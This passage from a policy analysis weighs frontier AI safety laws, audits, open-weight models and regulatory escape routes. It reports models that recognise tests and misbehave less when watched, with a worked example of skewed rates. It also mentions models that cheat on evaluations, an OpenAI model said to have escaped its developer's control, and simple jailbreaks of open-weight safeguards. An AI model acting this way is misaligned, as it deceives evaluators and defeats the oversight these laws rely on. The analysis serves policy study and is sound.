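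Wright and co-authors (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit, but this isn't a compliance rate. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be 45 percent if 40 of the 391 used a covered tool, but only 6 percent if 300 did. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

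Nearly all the published audits were favorable, reporting that each group's selection rate was at least 80 percent of the most successful group's, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had reasons not to publish bad results. An employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, and publishing the result could help a rejected applicant sue. Averaging the published audits would therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

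Enforcement did little to correct this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years, partly because the city's hotline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The state's auditors also found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the department's own review had found one problem. The department broadly agreed to improve its procedures, but no later study seems to have repeated the count of 391 employers, so it isn't clear whether more of them now comply.

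SB 53 leaves developers less room to decide whether they are covered, since computing power and revenue are fairly easy to check. But developers decide, at least at first, whether an incident meets the law's definition of reportable. If they report nothing, that could mean that nothing serious happened or that they read the definition narrowly, and the state couldn't tell which without inspecting the companies.

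### A voluntary comparison

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each is also to announce a plan for technical controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have a committee of independent board members review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House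 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord includes two developers that had avoided some or all of the EU's code, xAI's owner and Meta. On paper, it also goes beyond California's SB 53, which doesn't require an external auditor. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. If the six companies meet the deadlines, that will show that voluntary pledges can get developers to hire auditors quickly, but not whether the auditors would be willing to report damaging findings or whether a company would stay in the Accord once keeping its promises became expensive.

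Government testers could provide a check that companies don't pay for, but they may have their own problems with independence. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center, now called CAISSI, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A testing center under political direction might clear a favored company's model too easily or hold back a rival's, and outsiders would struggle to tell either decision from an honest technical judgment.

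### What a company's own report can miss

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to internal data in autumn 2026. METR concluded in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Faster progress may leave a company less time than it planned to prepare safeguards for its next model.

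SB 53 doesn't require developers to let outsiders criticize their reports, so Anthropic went beyond the legal minimum when it let METR do so. But if a developer with a good safety record can understate an important risk, regulators shouldn't rely on unaudited reports from developers with worse records. The public can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

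Test results can also mislead because models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but in only 0.2 percent of tasks it identifies as tests, and it identifies 80 percent of tests. An evaluator would measure a rate of 0.56 percent (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 2). The model would meet a floor that allowed at most 1 percent, although its true rate is twice that. Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does, and evaluators can make their tests more realistic. But unlike in Volkswagen's case, the measurement can be wrong even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

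Tests can also overstate a model's skill. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR report that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A model that steals the answers to a test may appear more skilled at the task than it is, but the cheating also reveals a different danger. A floor based on a single score could therefore be too strict about one risk and miss another.

### Why the record can't yet show an effect on harm

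The laws are very new. California's SB 53 has applied for eleven months, the EU has had enforcement powers for four, and New York's duties haven't started. ZwillGen notes that California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due before January 1, 2027. The catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent are so rare that even twenty years without one would prove little about whether the laws work.

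Counting smaller incidents would help, but the counts are hard to interpret. Models became much better at hacking in 2026, so more of them could break into outside systems even if developers took more care. Companies may also have disclosed more incidents. If the true number of incidents doubled while the share made public rose from 10 to 50 percent, the public count would rise tenfold. Anyone relying on that count alone would greatly overestimate the growth in danger, and might blame a law that had succeeded in making incidents public.

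There is also no good comparison group, because the same few companies are subject to the Californian and European rules at once. One EU provision might allow a partial comparison. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), while newer ones had to comply from the start. Researchers could compare how well the same company tests and documents its older and newer models, and check whether the difference shrinks as the deadline approaches. However, companies have reason to test their newest and most capable models more carefully anyway, and the comparison would measure precautions rather than harm.

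## Where AI work could go to escape a floor

Customers who find a covered developer's models too expensive or too restricted can switch to an open-weight model. The developer can move abroad, stop selling in a strict market, keep its best model for its own use, or stay below the threshold at which the rules apply. There is good evidence about how capable the alternatives are, but much less about whether safety rules have driven anyone to them.

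### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

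Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months (*Open-weight models*). In October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Earlier in 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). An older comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so public scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

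The safeguards on open-weight models are much weaker. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, but others have found similar results. The nonprofit SaferAI gave the previous version, GLM-5.2, a series of risky hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

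A Chinese open-weight model can still fall under Western law. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But a regulator can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, and anyone who has the file can remove its safeguards. The same is true of Ergo, even though an American company made it.

### What a few months are worth

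A floor on closed developers keeps a dangerous capability behind safeguards only until an open-weight model has it too. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had similarly strong abilities, so the defenders' head start lasted about five months.

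Five months is long enough to fix many software flaws permanently but too short to build vaccine factories, so the same lag would help much less against biological weapons. Even in software, a fix can give attackers information. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

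A slow approval process could use up the head start. Suppose open-weight models are three months behind, and a law makes each closed developer wait two months for permission to release. Defenders who get the model only on its release would have one month to prepare instead of three. A licensing law could avoid this by letting trusted defenders use the model during the wait, as Anthropic did voluntarily. The loss would also be smaller if open-weight developers train on closed models' answers, because they too would have to wait for the release.

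Customers are already moving to open-weight models, mainly because of price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes one software executive who says use surged in one quarter because the leading closed models are "too expensive", and another who says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. For a large developer, the cost of complying with current frontier AI laws is far too small to change that comparison. A floor would push more people toward open-weight models by making closed models refuse more requests than by raising their price, and some of the people who left over refusals would be the ones the safeguards were meant to stop.

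### The rules in China

China's rules for AI developers are stricter than the American state laws in one respect, because officials check a public service before it launches. Companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu must undergo security assessments and make two filings, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026*. The filings cover the developer's risk management, data protection, human oversight and robustness tests, among other things, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. China has no single national AI law, but it added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, as Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) reports.

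These checks can cause delays. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites research which found that regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for roughly six months in 2023. Once the paperwork became standard, regulators approved most leading Chinese models within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

But much of this regulation concerns content. The authorities want models to avoid politically sensitive answers, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names the labeling of AI-generated content as a main reason enforcement intensified in 2026. A model can pass a strict political review and still help someone hack a bank. GLM-5.3 came from a company subject to these rules, but its safeguards against hacking were easy to bypass.

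China has started to pay more attention to catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework, from 2025, included more on these risks and on open-source models than the first version did. It also concluded that China hopes to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed rules. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, and that month the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had brought up the danger of humans losing control of AI. In November, officials promised safety standards covering AI from development to deployment but gave no date, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

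China's government seems unlikely to stop open releases soon. Chinese AI companies invest far less than their American rivals, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* explains that Beijing compensates by letting developers around the world improve Chinese models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping reaffirmed his support for open-source AI despite speculation about a ban (Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026)). Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models?* interprets the speech more cautiously, as a sign that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness against security.

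### Moving abroad and leaving a market

A developer can't escape a rule about sales by moving its offices. If a San Francisco company moved to Dubai and kept selling in Paris, the AI Act would still apply to it. Moving helps only against a rule that depends on where the company trains its models or has its staff. Washing machine standards are rules about sales, while California's power plant rules depend on location.

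Training could move, but not quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. But the amount added each year is growing about 2.5-fold annually. If that continues and companies keep their old chips, about 60 percent of all capacity will be less than a year old. A developer unhappy with American rules could therefore keep its existing data centers and build the next ones in another country.

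Companies' and founders' statements about leaving are weaker evidence than their actions. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if the rules were too hard to follow, but it stayed and later signed the EU's code of practice. Abiri also cites a British survey in which 43 percent of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders can consider a move without committing to one. The survey's sponsor linked the departures to shortages of capital and skilled staff, and Britain hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

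Companies have kept AI products out of the EU, at least for a time. In June 2026 Apple said its new assistant, Siri AI, wouldn't be available on iPhones and iPads there. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple said the European Commission's reading of the act would force it to open users' data to other companies' assistants without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. The Commission replied that nothing in the act prohibits new products, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. This was the second time Apple had delayed its AI features in the EU (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

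Two earlier cases involved other kinds of rules. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said it needed more information. Google launched Bard there the next month. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a new version of its Llama model out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. At the time, Meta was in a dispute with European regulators over using people's posts as training data.

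None of these companies blamed a safety floor. The cases show that a large company will give up part of the European market for a while when a rule affects how its product works or what data it can use. A duty to write a safety framework is much less demanding. But a floor that banned a profitable feature, or delayed every release by months, might have the same effect.

When a company leaves a market, people there lose the product but still face some of the risk. If a company withdrew its model from France, someone in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. For catastrophic harms, a withdrawal therefore removes less risk than the fall in local use suggests.

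### Models that stay inside the company

A floor that applies only on release doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. This gap matters most for dangers that don't depend on release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and one can escape its developer's control, as an OpenAI model did in the Hugging Face attack.

Keeping a model inside the company isn't always bad for safety. If a model fails a release test and the developer shelves it, outsiders can't misuse it. The danger comes when the company uses the model for its own research, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers would get. This means giving up sales, which used to make it an expensive way to avoid a rule. But the more a model can speed up the company's own research, the less the company loses by delaying its release.

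Of the laws and bills described earlier, the SAFE AI Act draft would restrict internal use the most, because government evaluators would test models before developers could use them internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval only for a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address internal risks in their frameworks but not to ask permission. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers unreleased models.

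Even a law that covers internal use is harder to enforce on internal models than on released ones, because only the developer's staff can see them. A state would have to rely on inspectors or whistleblowers.

### Models and firms below the threshold

Compute thresholds work because, at any given time, more training computation usually makes a model more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 70 percent a year. If the computation for a given capability fell that fast, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 3 × 10^25 a year later and 9 × 10^24 after two years. It would then be below both the American and the European thresholds, and just as dangerous as before. (Part of the fall in cost came from cheaper chips, so the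 computation probably falls more slowly.)

Training the base model for DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that alarmed American politicians in January 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per word fragment. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet by Raschka's measure, R1 was only 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer also catch up to the performance of the leading models within a year.

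Modified models can also fall outside the rules. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the change most likely to make a model more dangerous falls below the threshold.

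Revenue thresholds are harder to exploit. California counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a company couldn't get under the threshold by splitting in two. A company with revenue of $490 million would also be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid compliance costs of around $1 million.

If developers held models just below a compute threshold, it would be hard to see in the data. Economists could detect French firms clustering below 50 employees because thousands of firms are about that size. Only a few developers train models near 10^26 operations, and not all of them publish how much compute they used, so a leaked planning document would be more informative than any statistical test.

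### Would a floor hand the lead to less careful rivals?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. On this view, a safety floor would slow careful developers, and careless ones would build the most powerful models.

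Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that the argument rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead gained by skipping safety work would last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Cheaper training, published research, leaks and researchers who change jobs all help followers catch up.

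The second assumption is that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri points out that a British program for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40 percent, and that the median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare a slow approval system with a faster one, so they show that good administration can reduce delays, but not that regulation causes none. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank law raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

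The third assumption is that being the first to develop dangerous AI capabilities makes a country safer, even if it deploys AI carelessly. Abiri argues that rivals would soon have the same capabilities, and the country would still face the risks it created by rushing.

Abiri's first point is the strongest, but it also weakens the case for floors. If rivals catch up within months whatever American developers do, they will soon have dangerous capabilities with or without an American law. A short lead also makes delays matter more. With Chinese models three months behind, a three-month wait for approval could be enough for a Chinese model to become the best one available to the public. If research continued during the wait, the lead would shrink by three months once, not with every new model. An incident report due in 15 days would cause no comparable delay.

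A floor could even protect a lead. Capabilities spread partly through theft and leaks, so requiring developers to guard model weights would slow rivals down. American companies also have advantages that a floor wouldn't take away. The four largest spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

The argument about losing the lead is therefore weak against current laws, which require reports and frameworks, and much stronger against a slow licensing system that binds only one country. It also assumes rivals are less careful. Evidence on open-weight safeguards supports that assumption for hacking, but we can infer little from it about how Chinese developers protect their internal models.

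### How much movement would cancel the benefit

The examples below apply the break-even formula from the beginning to these escape routes. Their values are invented, and each example sets the covered developers' hazard before the floor at 1.

| Illustration | Covered hazard after the floor | Hazard where the work goes | Share that must move to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful developer moves to a country with milder rules | 0.8 | 1.1 | 67% |
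| Office work moves to an open-weight model that makes more mistakes | 0.8 | 1.5 | 29% |
| AI agents with access to company networks move to a model with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| The same, but covered developers comply mostly on paper | 0.95 | 10 | 0.6% |

The break-even share depends most on the hazard at the destination. If that hazard were 15 instead of 1.5 in the second row, the share would fall from 29 percent to 1.4 percent. The covered hazard can fall by 1 at most, but the hazard at the destination could be anywhere from slightly higher to a hundred times higher. Researchers also know less about it than about any of the other numbers. They have measured how capable open-weight models are and how often these models refuse dangerous requests, but neither measurement gives a rate of harm.

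The people who move may also differ from those who stay. Suppose a covered model has 1,000 users, including 10 attackers who each do 1 unit of harm, and a floor's safeguards stop all 10. Six of them then switch to an open-weight model that is several months behind, and each does half as much harm with it. Total harm falls from 10 units to 3. The 0.6 percent of users who moved canceled 30 percent of the floor's benefit.

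These attackers can't make the floor do more harm than good as long as the open-weight model is a worse tool for them. The exception is an attacker whom the closed developer would have noticed and reported, since nobody monitors a downloaded model. Ordinary customers could make the floor harmful overall. A company that switches to save money may not notice that the cheaper model is more likely to delete its records or obey a hacker's hidden instructions, and its accidents would then be more harmful than if the floor had never existed.
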